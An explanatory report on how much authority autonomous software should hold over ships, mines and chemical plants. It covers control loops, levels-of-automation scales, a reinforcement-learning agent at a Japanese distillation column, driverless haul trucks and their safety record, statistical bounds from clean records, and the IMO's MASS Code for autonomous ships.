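# How much authority AI systems should hold over ships, mines and plants

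## What does it mean for a machine to hold authority over a ship, a mine or a plant?

Ships, mines and chemical plants have been partly automated for generations. An autopilot holds a ship on its heading and a controller holds a reactor at its temperature, and nobody approves each movement of the rudder or the valve. Newer software makes larger choices, such as picking a route, giving way to traffic, or setting the temperature that the older controller holds. An agent is software of this kind, which chooses and carries out control actions on physical equipment. Its authority is the set of actions it may take without a person approving each one. Engineers, owners and regulators disagree about how large that set should be.

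During a demonstration, the Japanese car ferry Olympia Dream Seto detected a ship ahead and rerouted by itself, according to JST, Japan's science and technology agency. The ferry is 65.56 metres long and has room for 500 passengers. It makes four round trips a day on a 70-minute route to the island of Shodoshima, according to The Nippon Foundation's *World's First Fully Autonomous Passenger Ferry to Start Commercial Service in Japan*. Rerouting is ordinary seamanship, but a badly timed turn can put a ferry across another ship's bow. The decision used to belong to an officer on the bridge, acting for the master, who is legally in command. The question of authority is who may make that decision now.

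A machine's authority over a ship depends partly on what people permit it to do. NYK (2026), a Japanese shipping company, describes two official inspections. A ship that passes the first, a design inspection, becomes an "initial-stage autonomous ship", and people must take part in every task of the navigation system. After passing the second, it may sail as an autonomous ship with its regular crew and no developers aboard. Passing the second inspection does not make the software better at steering around other ships, but it allows the software to do more. The ferry Olympia Dream Seto passed the two inspections in July and December 2025. Its operator was more cautious than the inspections required. According to JST, it planned to wait until the crew knew the autonomous functions better before using them fully.

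What a machine is permitted to do is often confused with what it can do, who can stop it and who answers for it. The electric ship Marit shows how these differ. It was designed to cross the Oslofjord with nobody aboard. In July 2026, according to Krogness's *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, it still carried two people who could take control if necessary while it awaited final approval. The ship was capable of crossing without them but did not yet have the authority to do so. The two people could stop it, but it does not follow that they should answer for a flaw in software they neither wrote nor chose.

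Confusing capability, authority and responsibility causes practical problems. If a good test record counts as permission, the machine gains authority that nobody granted. If the person nearest the stop button automatically takes the blame, owners can cheaply shield themselves by hiring someone to sit there. Even a sign-off, meaning a person's approval of a particular action before the machine carries it out, may involve very little human judgement. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote a United States delegation on weapons: an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve recommended strikes exercises "little, if any, judgment over the use of force".

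### Control loops and the layers of a site

Nearly all physical automation rests on one arrangement, the control loop. A sensor measures something, such as the temperature in a reactor. A controller compares the measurement with a setpoint, the target value, and sends a correction to an actuator, such as a motorised valve. The valve changes the process, the sensor measures the result, and the cycle starts again. In the simplest controller the correction is proportional to the error:

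u = K(r − y)

Here r is the setpoint, y the measurement, K a fixed number that an engineer picks, and u the change in the valve from its resting position. If the setpoint is 80 degrees, the reactor is at 77, and K is 2 percent of valve travel per degree, the controller opens the steam valve by 6 percent. Many industrial controllers add a term for accumulated error and another for how quickly the error is changing.

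A loop like this has a great deal of authority over the valve but none over its setpoint of 80. Somebody has to choose that number, and if an agent does, say to save fuel, its one decision affects every valve movement that follows. A ship's autopilot is the same sort of loop, with a compass as its sensor, the rudder as its actuator and a heading as its setpoint. Turning to avoid another vessel means changing the heading. In a driverless mine truck, loops hold the speed and path, while other software may decide where the truck goes and which truck gives way.

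Engineers stack these loops in layers. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) maps the layers with the long-standing Purdue model. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, wrote this guidance with agencies in six other countries. Operational technology, or OT, means the computers and devices that monitor and move physical equipment.

| Layer | What sits there | Examples of AI use in CISA's guidance |
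|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train models |
| 1: local controllers | Small computers that regulate one process or production line | Spotting anomalies, balancing loads, keeping a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Operators' screens and control systems for one process | Detecting early signs of equipment trouble and alerting operators |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management and data archives | Predicting maintenance needs, recommending actions to operators |
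| 4 and 5: business networks | Company computing | Improving workflows with agents and language models, analysing plant data |

In most uses at the supervisory layers, the model warns or recommends, and an operator decides whether to change the process. But a model in a local controller can balance a load without waiting for anyone. CISA places language models mainly on the business networks, where they may work on data exported from the plant. An agent there can't operate a valve unless someone connects it to the plant's controls.

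Many hazardous plants also have a safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and valves whose only task is to bring the plant to a safe state. Interlocks, which are fixed rules in the control equipment, block or force an action under a given condition. Any claim that machines should never have the final say has to account for these old devices. An emergency valve that closes at high pressure, for example, does so without anyone's approval. Its authority is total, but it covers only that one act, under a condition that engineers specified in advance.

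### Four stages and ten steps

The ferry's turn involved several pieces of work. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided such work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. They argued that a designer can automate each stage to a different degree. The International Maritime Organization's non-mandatory *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) defines a "control action" as any of the same four stages.

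An older and better-known tool is the ten-step scale from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the form that the 2000 paper gave it, the scale runs roughly as follows:

1. The person decides and does everything without help.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
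3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always tells the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and tells the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and tells the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides and acts while ignoring the person.

The big change in authority comes between steps 5 and 6. A distracted operator who does nothing blocks the action at step 5 but lets it through at step 6. This is the difference between having a human in the loop, where the machine acts only after a person approves, and a human on the loop, where it acts while a person watches and can intervene. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026), a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, treats this as the crucial distinction among ways of overseeing a machine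 and adds two other arrangements. A human can be out of the loop, with no routine part in the decision, or in command, setting the goals and limits within which the machine works.

People have expected more of the ten-step scale than it can provide. Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, presents it as an answer to the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance, but the 1978 report had never set out to provide any. Such scales also do not reliably predict how people will behave. Jamieson and Skraaning, two human-factors researchers, agree with their colleague David Kaber that models of types and levels of automation may fail to describe what operators do in complex systems.

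Shneiderman (2020), a computer scientist, objects that a single scale from human control to computer autonomy implies that more of one must mean less of the other. He treats them as two separate dimensions and wants designers to aim high on both. An autopilot with a clear display and a working disengage button is highly automatic, yet the officer beside it is still in control. That seems right, provided the officer has time to use the button.

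### One ship through the four stages

Imagine an uncrewed coastal cargo ship on a course that will take it close to a fishing boat. Its radar and cameras gather information continuously, without anyone approving each radar sweep. The software also selects what people ashore see. In the Norwegian-backed shore-control design that Krogness describes, the shore crew normally sees only the most critical information so that it can watch several ships, and the system alerts the crew when one of them has a problem. Choosing what to leave off the screen is consequential, even though this stage looks harmless.

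Next the software works out what the object is, where it is heading and how close the two vessels will come. A person could check this, but only if they knew there was something to check. If the software mistakes the fishing boat for a patch of waves, it sends no alert or request for approval.

The next stage is the decision. Suppose the owner lets the agent change course by up to 20 degrees in open water and report to shore afterwards, but requires human approval in the harbour approach. The same software is then at step 7 of the ten-step scale at sea and step 5 near port. The last stage, moving the rudder, is automatic in both places.

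It would be hard to assign this ship a "level of autonomy", because an average across the stages would describe none of them and would leave out everything else aboard. The same owner might let software run the pumps unattended but require a person's approval before flooding the engine room with carbon dioxide, which puts out a fire but kills anyone still inside. This is the sort of reason the MASS Code applies to each function separately, even when a ship has people aboard to handle other work.

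Plants vary in the same way, and also from hour to hour. Bainbridge (1983) noted that a process plant may automate normal running and shutdown while operators handle start-up and abnormal conditions by hand. Firlej and Taeihagh describe a starker contrast between two kinds of weapon. Precision-guided munitions move and trigger by themselves, and some also navigate, but people pick the target. The Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun uses motion detectors to target autonomously, but its movement, navigation and triggering are not autonomous. "Partly autonomous" would be a fair description of both weapons, but it omits what most people want to know, namely which functions the machine performs by itself.

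In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026), a vice president at the ship-certifying body ABS, calls autonomy a continuum that still relies on people aboard or ashore. That improves on a choice between crewed and uncrewed, but it still places ships on a single scale. The "Level 4" label on the Japanese container ship Genbu is more informative because it comes with a boundary. The ship can manage her own navigation within defined limits, such as specific routes or mapped coastal corridors (The Nippon Foundation, 2026). A "Level 5" ship could pilot herself anywhere, in all conditions.

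Those limits are part of the operational envelope, the documented conditions and limits within which a ship or machine may run as designed. A fallback state is a predefined condition that the machine enters when it can no longer stay within that envelope. For example, a mine truck might stop. An override occurs when a person takes control of a function from the machine. Someone or something must have the authority to judge when the machine has left its envelope, when it should enter a fallback state and when a person should take over. If only the software can detect that a ship has left its envelope, the software also determines when people can intervene.

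### The case for wide authority and the case for narrow

Speed is the clearest argument for giving a machine wide authority. Sharma and Pursiainen give the example of electricity grids, where software balances loads within milliseconds and can stop one failure from setting off others. A person could not approve each step in time. For such tasks people have to exercise their judgement earlier, when they design and test the system and set its limits, which Firlej and Taeihagh call indirect control. A machine acting alone may therefore still be acting on choices people made with care.

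Supporters also expect software to be more consistent than a tired crew. One stated aim of the programme behind the Genbu was to reduce accidents from human error, according to The Nippon Foundation's *World's 1st Automated Coastal Container Vessel (MASS) Enters Commercial Service* (2026). The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because accident statistics rarely include the accidents that people averted, and software makes mistakes of its own. The benefit of taking people out of danger is easier to accept. If a robot inspects a flooded tunnel, for example, nobody has to enter it.

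There is an economic reason too. The Genbu programme also aimed to ease crew shortages, and Krogness cites a 2021 industry estimate that shipping would lack about 89,000 officers by 2026. Moving a crew ashore does not by itself let it handle more ships. Håvard Nordahl, of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF Ocean, told Krogness that ships must become more independent so that one crew can oversee several of them. Reducing the number of officers therefore depends on ships acting without approval most of the time, because an owner who required approval for every turn would soon need the officers back.

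The first argument for giving AI systems only narrow authority is that they may fail in situations nobody foresaw. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that these systems cope with variation that resembles their training data but struggle when failures cascade through connected systems in ways the data never contained. The machine may then do nothing, fall back on a brittle routine, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. Some of the resulting harm is permanent. A ship with plenty of sea room can correct a poor heading a minute later, but no one can recover toxic gas once it has left the tank. Sharma and Pursiainen want humans to approve high-consequence actions in advance, and they warn that delegation makes it less clear how responsibility is divided among designers, operators, owners and the system itself.

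Human oversight is an imperfect remedy, because stress, overload and bias wear down people's judgement in the same crises where the machine performs worst. Bainbridge observed earlier that the difficulties of both automatic and manual control depend on how predictable the process is. Predictable tasks with minor, reversible mistakes are good candidates for wide machine authority, while human sign-off is better suited to unfamiliar tasks where a mistake would be permanent and there is an hour to think. Decisions that are both urgent and irreversible are harder to assign, such as when a ferry with 500 people aboard meets another ship at close quarters and has seconds to turn.

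## What do AI systems already decide alone, and what does their record prove?

Most of the decisions that software now makes alone on industrial sites are small and routine, such as opening a valve slightly or stopping a truck because a water cart is in the way. Systems that make these decisions have run for years, and companies cite that running time when they propose to automate more. How far it supports their proposals depends on what the systems were free to decide in those years, and on how much a clean record of a given length can establish about rare failures.

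### Two valves at Yokkaichi

Since 2022, an AI agent from Yokogawa, a maker of industrial control systems, has controlled part of a distillation column at an ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by heating a mixture to separate substances that boil at similar temperatures.

Much of the plant already ran automatically, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), an article produced with Yokogawa's support. But operators still adjusted two valves at this column about every 15 minutes. They had to keep the liquid level steady and the product pure while using as much waste heat as possible to save steam. These aims compete. Rain or snow could also change the air temperature suddenly and upset the balance, as Yokogawa (2022) explained, and conventional controllers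 do badly when several disturbances happen at once.

The agent learned its task by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. In Yokogawa (2023), Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, which developed the algorithm with Yokogawa, calls the design of the reward the key to the method. Whoever writes the reward decides, in effect, how much steam a steadier level is worth. The operator at the valve used to make that judgement, but engineers now largely make it in advance when they write the reward formula.

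ENEOS and Yokogawa widened the agent's authority in stages. They first built a simulator of the column from its design information and operating data, so the agent could make its early mistakes there. Engineers then used records of past operation to check what the trained agent would have done, including when problems occurred. They also ran it on live data and asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. If the engineers could not explain its behaviour, or the energy saving was unclear, they retrained it.

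For the next six months the agent could only recommend valve settings. Operators reviewed each one and typed those they accepted into the control system by hand. The companies then let the agent set the valves directly, with operators supervising it instead of approving each setting. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". The agent had to stay within rule-based limits, the plant's existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch the agent off and return to conventional control.

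In its first long test, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, the agent ran the process for 35 days without a manual takeover or any off-specification product, according to Control Global. The test resumed after a scheduled maintenance shutdown and continued for most of a year, while the outdoor temperature varied by about 40°C. The same model stayed in use even though engineers had modified the plant during the shutdown. ENEOS formally adopted the agent in March 2023. By 2026 it had been in routine production for more than four years, including regular shutdowns, "without model-related problems".

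The companies also report using about 40 percent less steam than under manual control. A footnote in Yokogawa's 2023 announcement gives the baseline as the steam that operators previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the figure does not mean that the plant's total energy use fell by 40 percent.

All of these figures come from the two companies, one of which sells the product. Their wording also loosened over time, from "no manual takeover" to "no model-related problems." The first is a fairly strict test, since an operator who takes control of the valves for any reason breaks the record. Under the second, the companies could reasonably leave out a takeover caused by a failed sensor. The four years also include shutdowns, when the agent had nothing to control.

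ENEOS also chose the task carefully. Sakura said the team passed over processes that existing controllers already handled well and looked for one with frequent operator actions, a clear control objective and useful data. That was sensible, but it means the column was an unusually good candidate, so success there is weaker evidence about processes with less clear goals or poorer data.

### Driverless trucks and reserved roads

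Mines have much more experience with driverless machines. Komatsu, a Japanese equipment maker, brought the first commercial autonomous haulage system to market in 2008. In such a system, dump trucks with nobody in the cab carry ore and waste rock around an open pit. The trucks operate more like trains than like the free-roaming robots they resemble.

*Safety Concept and Architecture for Autonomous Haulage System in Mining* (Ishimoto and Hamada, 2020), by two Hitachi engineers, describes a design in which fleet software in an office gives each truck a destination, such as an excavator or a dumping area. An operator may pick the destination directly, or the software may keep issuing trips that somebody set up beforehand. Traffic-control software then turns each trip into smaller driving instructions.

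Hitachi's traffic software divides the mine's roads into sections and allows only one driverless truck in each, a technique borrowed from railways, according to Hamada and Saito in *Autonomous Haulage System for Mining Rationalization*. A truck can drive through its own section without contacting the office. As it nears the end, it requests the next section and stops if it doesn't get permission. If two roads merge and truck A already holds the section where they meet, the software refuses that section to truck B, which waits.

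The truck follows a stored map using satellite positioning and motion sensors, and it slows or stops if its sensors detect an obstacle. It decides little beyond steering, speed and when to brake. It doesn't choose where to go, and in this design it isn't allowed to leave its route to get around an obstacle. The traffic software in the office has more authority than any truck because it decides which trucks may move.

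Graders, bulldozers and water carts with human drivers share the pit but have no fixed routes, so the software can't reserve sections for them. Instead, a screen in each cab shows which sections are reserved for driverless trucks. The software also draws a buffer ahead of each crewed vehicle. When the buffer overlaps a truck's section, the screen warns the driver and the software slows or stops the truck.

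People in the office watch the fleet, and workers in the pit can stop a truck remotely. Ishimoto and Hamada class this remote stop, and a cap on the truck's speed near crewed vehicles, as safety functions, which must work even when the ordinary driving software has failed. Both functions are designed for a mine that has already trained its staff, enforced its traffic rules and put up barriers, and the two engineers state that the system's functions cannot ensure safety by themselves. A mine's good safety record is therefore partly the result of its barriers and training.

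The number of autonomous haul trucks worldwide grew from 1,070 in 2022 (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, 2024) to 5,684 by July 2026 (GlobalData, *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026*, 2026). The later total includes trucks that are only "autonomous-ready", so fewer were running without drivers.

China accounts for 3,843 of these trucks. It had 562 in 2024 and 2,090 a year later, according to earlier GlobalData counts reported by Mining Technology, so most of the Chinese fleet has worked for two years or less. The longer records come mainly from outside China. Komatsu commissioned its thousandth very large autonomous truck in April 2026, and its customers had by then moved more than 11.5 billion tonnes with the system (Komatsu, 2026). Caterpillar had 827 autonomous trucks in operation at the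 end of 2025, up from 690 a year before, according to InvestMETS's *Caterpillar powers on* (2026). Older trucks can also be converted. At the Roy Hill iron ore mine in Australia, a converted fleet of 78 has moved over 500 million tonnes, according to The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026).

### Whether driverless trucks hurt fewer people

Manufacturers present the injury record as excellent. By September 2024, Caterpillar's autonomous trucks had hauled more than 8.6 billion tonnes "with no reported injuries", according to the company's *Cat® MineStar™ Command for hauling manages the autonomous ecosystem* (2024). Even if the company's claim is accurate, it doesn't separate the benefit of safe driving from the benefit of having nobody in the truck. A driverless truck that slides off a ramp has no occupant to injure, so the lack of injuries is not evidence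 that the software drives well. Keeping people out of trucks is still a real gain for miners, and for some purposes the most important one.

Comparisons of incidents come closer to measuring how well the trucks are driven, but their results differ widely. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report that haul truck incidents fell by more than 90 percent at BHP's Jimblebar mine in Western Australia over the four years in which it introduced autonomous haulage. They cite *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022), but its abstract gives a far smaller difference between manually driven and driverless trucks. In the financial years 2014 to 2018, manually driven trucks averaged 968 incidents per million hours and driverless trucks 866.

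That is a difference of about 11 percent. Both figures may be correct, because one measures a fall over time at a whole mine and the other compares trucks. A mine that is automating also redesigns its roads, retrains its staff and keeps people out of the pit, and any of these could reduce incidents. The hourly comparison isolates the trucks better, but it is weak evidence for even a modest advantage. The study covered 998 incidents in total, and if they were independent, chance alone could plausibly produce a gap this large.

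The more useful finding from Pascoe and colleagues is that the most frequent hazard was the driver's awareness with manual trucks and the condition of the road, including objects on it, with driverless trucks. They conclude that automation transformed the mine's risks but did not eliminate them.

Incident reports to the Western Australian regulator fit that conclusion. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues examined 53 published summaries involving autonomous haul trucks from January 2010 to May 2021. In 18 of them, a vehicle with a driver strayed into the path reserved for a driverless truck, and seven of those ended in a collision. In ten others, trucks lost grip on wet roads. The researchers still judge the collision risk to be markedly lower than with manual trucks, and cite Rio Tinto's report of roughly a tenfold difference in near misses between its autonomous and manual sites. But the summaries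 can't be used to calculate an accident rate, because they cover only the cases the regulator chose to publicise and don't count the hours without incident.

Driverless trucks have continued to have serious accidents. *Implications of an autonomous truck incident*, in Australia's Mining Monthly, reports that one reversed into an excavator at the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland. *Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents*, by Cambero, Siniawski and colleagues, reports that a union at Chile's Escondida copper mine warned of danger after two accidents.

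### Ships in trials and ships in service

The record at sea is harder to interpret, because a ship may be in commercial service while its crew is still getting used to the autonomous functions, as on the Olympia Dream Seto. A year of that ferry's crossings therefore doesn't show how long the software was in control. Only a log of when the software was in charge and when the crew took over would show that.

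Kei says the industry's attention is moving from early ideas of fully unmanned ships to operations that people supervise or support remotely. One such project involves an ore carrier owned by Polaris Shipping, a Korean company. The ship can carry about 325,000 tonnes and spends much of its time on long, empty stretches of ocean. Polaris wants to know whether the bridge could be left without an officer there.

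In June 2026, Polaris signed an agreement to study a conditionally unmanned bridge with the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, its navigation-software affiliate Avikus, and ABS. The software would navigate alone only under defined low-risk conditions, and officers would staff the bridge for the rest of the voyage, according to MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026). Polaris will use its own operating data to set the boundary between unmanned and manned operation, taking into account how long the crew needs to respond. ABS will assess the concept's safety.

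This is a design study, and it has not yet involved any unmanned sailing. The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* refers to a "test", but the tasks it lists are setting technical requirements, modifying the ship's design and checking compliance. Avikus already has a product at sea, a navigation support system that HD Hyundai fits as standard on new ships. Because that system assists officers on the bridge, its record may show that it gives good advice, which is useful to know before removing the officers, but it can't show what happens without them.

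Small uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles now survey seabeds, inspect pipelines and cables, and monitor wind farms as ordinary commercial work, according to Offshore Engineer's *Autonomy Offshore* (2026), but the article describes a large cargo ship crossing an ocean without a crew as a longer-term prospect. It also cites a market count of 825 uncrewed and autonomous systems from more than 300 companies. That count covers designs and prototypes on offer, so it gives little idea of how many vessels are in use.

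Many of these craft have limited authority. Offshore Engineer describes the surface vessels as robots that people control remotely or that follow a preprogrammed mission. A boat that follows lines drawn by a surveyor has no crew, but it makes few choices, so its hours at sea shouldn't count as evidence about software that has to give way to a tanker.

Ocean Infinity, a marine survey company, runs several uncrewed vessels at once on coastal surveillance in the Middle East. Haagensen (2026), one of its executives, writes in *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn't Mean Operating Without People* that operators in a control centre ashore monitor the vessels and intervene when required, and describes control as "redistributed, not removed". The arrangement keeps crews out of rough seas, but the company has to plan how each vessel will recover from a fault, because there may be nobody near enough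 to fix it. This is the company's own account. To judge how independent the vessels are, an outsider would want to know how often the operators step in and what would have happened if they hadn't.

### How much a clean record can establish

Suppose a machine has run for T hours without a failure. If failures occur at random at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the probability of a clean run of that length is:

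P(no failure in T hours) = e^(−λT)

The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. Statisticians commonly look for the rate at which its probability falls to 5 percent, and treat anything higher as implausible:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, which gives λ = 2.996/T, or about 3/T

If a system runs without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about three divided by the hours it ran. For the 840-hour test at Yokkaichi, that is 3/840, or one failure per 280 hours. An agent that failed every 12 days on average would still have about a one in twenty chance of getting through those 35 days without a fault. Four years of continuous running is about 35,000 hours, which lowers the bound to one failure per 11,700 hours, or one every 16 months. Subtracting the shutdowns would raise the bound somewhat.

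The bound is a ceiling, and the true rate may be far below it. The trouble is that the ceiling comes down slowly:

| To show fewer than one failure per | Clean hours needed | One machine, running nonstop | 100 identical machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 30 hours |
| 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 12.5 days |
| 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| 1,000,000 hours | 3,000,000 | 342 years | 3.4 years |

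A machine that fails once can still support the same claim about its failure rate, but it needs a little over 50% more running time. One failure in T hours raises the upper bound on that rate from 3/T to about 4.7/T.

Whether a bound on the failure rate is good enough depends on what the failure would do. If the worst plausible result is some impure butadiene every 16 months, ENEOS can tolerate it, and the steam savings probably pay for it many times over, but a release of toxic gas that often would be intolerable. The clean record at Yokkaichi gives the same weak bound for both events, since neither happened. Nobody seriously expects the column to cause a disaster every 16 months, but that confidence comes from the interlocks, the narrow limits on the agent and the physics of the column rather than from the record.

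The calculation also assumes a constant failure rate, which real machines rarely have. All 840 hours of the first Yokkaichi test fell in one winter. The year that followed was more informative than its length alone suggests, because it included summer heat, daily changes in the raw material and a modified plant. Even so, hours of steady running provide little evidence about start-up.

For a ship, it may be better to count close encounters with other vessels than hours. An ore carrier could sail for weeks without one, and its software could log thousands of failure-free hours without being tested on the decision that matters most. By the same arithmetic, after 300 encounters without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is 3/300, so as many as one encounter in a hundred might still go wrong.

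Another assumption is that the software stays the same. Thirty-four years of evidence about one version is of little use if the maker replaces it every few months. Komatsu says it is building mining machines that will "continuously evolve", which may well make them safer. But each substantial update makes the old record weaker evidence about the new machine, and the owner then has to argue that the change couldn't have affected the behaviour in question.

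A large fleet builds up a record quickly, but that record may not cover rare conditions. Caterpillar's total of 8.6 billion tonnes would be about 30 million loads if each weighed 290 tonnes, the capacity of Komatsu's most widely used model. With no injuries, the upper bound on the injury rate would be around one per 10 million loads. If the reporting is complete, that is much stronger evidence than one column can provide. But a hundred trucks in the same pit work in the same weather and run the same code. They may all have a flaw that only appears in a once-a-decade storm, and four months of dry running by the whole fleet would miss it.

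A clean record also reflects the safeguards in place at the time. At Yokkaichi the agent worked within fixed limits, with interlocks as a backup and operators watching. Its record is good evidence for continuing on the same terms, or trying them on a similar column, but poor evidence for loosening the limits or removing the operators. Judging how much the record depended on those safeguards would require knowing how often the agent hit a limit and how many of its recommendations the operators rejected during the six months of manual entry. At the old pace of one adjustment every 15 minutes, the operators would have had about 17,500 chances to reject a recommendation in that time.

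### What simulators and near misses can add

Developers can't wait 34 years, so they look for evidence that accumulates faster, most obviously from simulation. Hitachi tested its traffic control with a few real trucks and many virtual ones because, as Hamada and Saito note, assembling a test fleet of about 100 trucks was impractical. Both kinds of truck used the same traffic server and radio equipment. Engineers can also repeatedly make a simulated truck lose contact at the worst moment without endangering anyone.

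But a million simulated hours without a failure put a bound on the failure rate only in the simulator. If its designers didn't model how an overwatered ramp behaves, the virtual trucks will never slide on it. The checks at Yokkaichi against past operating data partly avoid this weakness, since the disturbances in those records were real. But the records show only how the column responded to the operators' valve settings. If the agent would have chosen other settings, engineers still need a model to work out what would have followed. Simulation is therefore best at finding faults and ruling out bad designs. It can support a claim about rare failures only as far as somebody has checked the simulator against the real site.

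Near misses are evidence from the real site, and there are more of them than accidents. In the Western Australian summaries, 11 of the 18 intrusions into a truck's path ended without a collision. In several, drivers misread the screen meant to show them where the trucks were going, or were looking at it when they should have been watching the road. A count of injuries would never have revealed this common cause, and a mine can respond by moving the screen long before it has enough accidents to calculate a rate.

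Near misses can also reveal how two ordinary faults might combine. In one case, a light vehicle drove through a junction less than ten metres from a driverless truck, which had braked to a stop. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suspect that the driver went through deliberately, trusting the truck to stop. They point out that the same behaviour on a slippery road could plausibly kill someone. Neither that combination nor a resulting death had occurred, so no one could have identified this risk from a bound based on past deaths.

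Counts of near misses depend on who is recording. The driver at that junction didn't report the incident, which was found by replaying recorded data. A manual truck might have left no such data, so a driverless fleet can look worse because it records more. The same logs could support an owner's case for giving a machine wider authority, provided the owner also publishes the unfavourable figures: how often a limit blocked the machine, how often an interlock tripped and how often a person took over.

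## What may a machine decide under the rules for autonomous ships?

An owner who wants a ship's software to act without approval must persuade the flag state, the country that registers the ship and oversees its safety. Until 2026, flag states handled such requests through experimental approvals and one-off arrangements. In May of that year, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the MASS Code, the first worldwide safety standard for ships that software or people ashore can run. The trade publication gCaptain describes this as formal recognition that autonomous ships are a legitimate category, but not a "regulatory green light" for unmanned fleets crossing oceans under AI control.

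### Which ships the Code covers, and when it will bind

The MASS Code applies to cargo ships covered by SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea. It also applies to their remote operations centres, where people can operate some or all of a ship's functions from off the ship. The Code does not cover warships or high-speed cargo craft. The U.S. Coast Guard gives the lower size limit as 500 gross tonnage, though IMO invites governments to apply the Code to smaller ships where they can. A flag state applies the Code only when it finds the existing rules impracticable or insufficient for what the ship's systems do.

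Some of the best-known autonomous ships therefore fall outside the Code. The Olympia Dream Seto does because it is a passenger ferry. The electric ship Marit does because it crosses a Norwegian fjord, and the relevant part of SOLAS generally covers only international voyages. National law governs both ships, unless their governments choose to apply the Code as well.

The Code took effect on 1 July 2026 as a voluntary standard. Work on a binding version should follow in 2028, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*. Under IMO's timetable, governments would adopt that version in 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session* records that several delegations called these dates unrealistic and suggested 2036. The working group that drafted the Code conceded that 2032 was ambitious. It kept the 2030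 target for adoption but may revisit it.

In the meantime, IMO wants governments and companies to report how the Code works in practice, during what it calls an experience-building phase. The working group ran out of time in May to design this phase, so the task passed to the committee's next session, which IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) schedules for 14 to 18 December. Ships could therefore sail under the Code for more than five months before governments agree on what to record. Under the Code, operators should store their logs for at least 30 days, so an operator that keeps them only that long will have lost its July data before the committee meets.

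### How the Code divides decisions

The Code defines an agent as a human or a piece of software that performs or supervises control actions. For each autonomous or remotely operated function, the owner must state which agents perform it, which agents supervise it and where they are. The supervisor can be another piece of software, but people must still be able to oversee the ship's operation. This division of roles may change during a voyage.

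The flag state attaches a record of these arrangements to the ship's safety certificate. Take the uncrewed coastal cargo ship imagined earlier, whose owner lets the software turn by up to 20 degrees in open water but requires approval near port. Part of its record might look like this:

| Part of voyage | Function | Who performs it | Who supervises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open water | Avoiding collisions | Navigation software aboard | Remote operator |
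| Open water | Monitoring stability | Stability software aboard | Separate checking software |
| Harbour approach | Avoiding collisions | Navigation software, once a remote operator approves each turn | Master, ashore |
| Any | Flooding the engine room with carbon dioxide | Remote operator | Master, ashore |

The Code divides navigation into planning the voyage, keeping track of the surroundings, avoiding collisions and groundings, and following the route. Software may perform any or all of these tasks. Its decisions to avoid a collision must be timely, be based on an assessment of the risk, stay within the ship's safe operating limits and not create another intolerable danger. None of these conditions requires a person's approval, so software may turn a loaded cargo ship out of another vessel's path without it.

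Software may draft the voyage plan, but the master must check and approve the plan, and any change to it, before it takes effect. The software then follows the route within preset limits and must alert the master if circumstances call for a deviation. This division of work is sensible because the master usually has hours to study a route before sailing, but there may be only minutes to decide whether to turn for traffic.

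However, the rules do not define where a deviation ends and a change of plan begins. A brief turn to avoid a fishing boat is clearly a deviation and going forty miles around a storm is a change of plan, but a series of brief turns is harder to classify. If the ship meets one fishing boat after another and turns the same way each time, every turn may be good collision avoidance, yet together they could take the ship along a route that no master approved, towards water that no one has checked for depth.

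### The master and the people ashore

Whatever the software does, one human master is responsible for the ship at any time, though several masters may take turns during a voyage. The master may be at a remote operations centre, but should be aboard if anyone else is.

IMO had little choice but to keep a human master. The Code must conform to the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which countries cannot set aside by adopting a voluntary standard. According to Legal Service India's summary of Article 94 of the convention, a flag state must ensure that each ship is under the command of a master and officers with suitable qualifications. Software holds no such qualifications, so it cannot be the master, though it may do much of a master's work.

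The rules require the master to be aboard whenever anyone else is, which has some odd effects. On the Polaris ore carrier, the master would have to be aboard, perhaps asleep in a cabin, even while the bridge was empty. Read literally, the requirement would also mean that an uncrewed ship needed a master aboard once it rescued people from a sinking yacht. The drafters presumably did not intend this, since the chapter on search and rescue provides for survivors to communicate with a remote centre.

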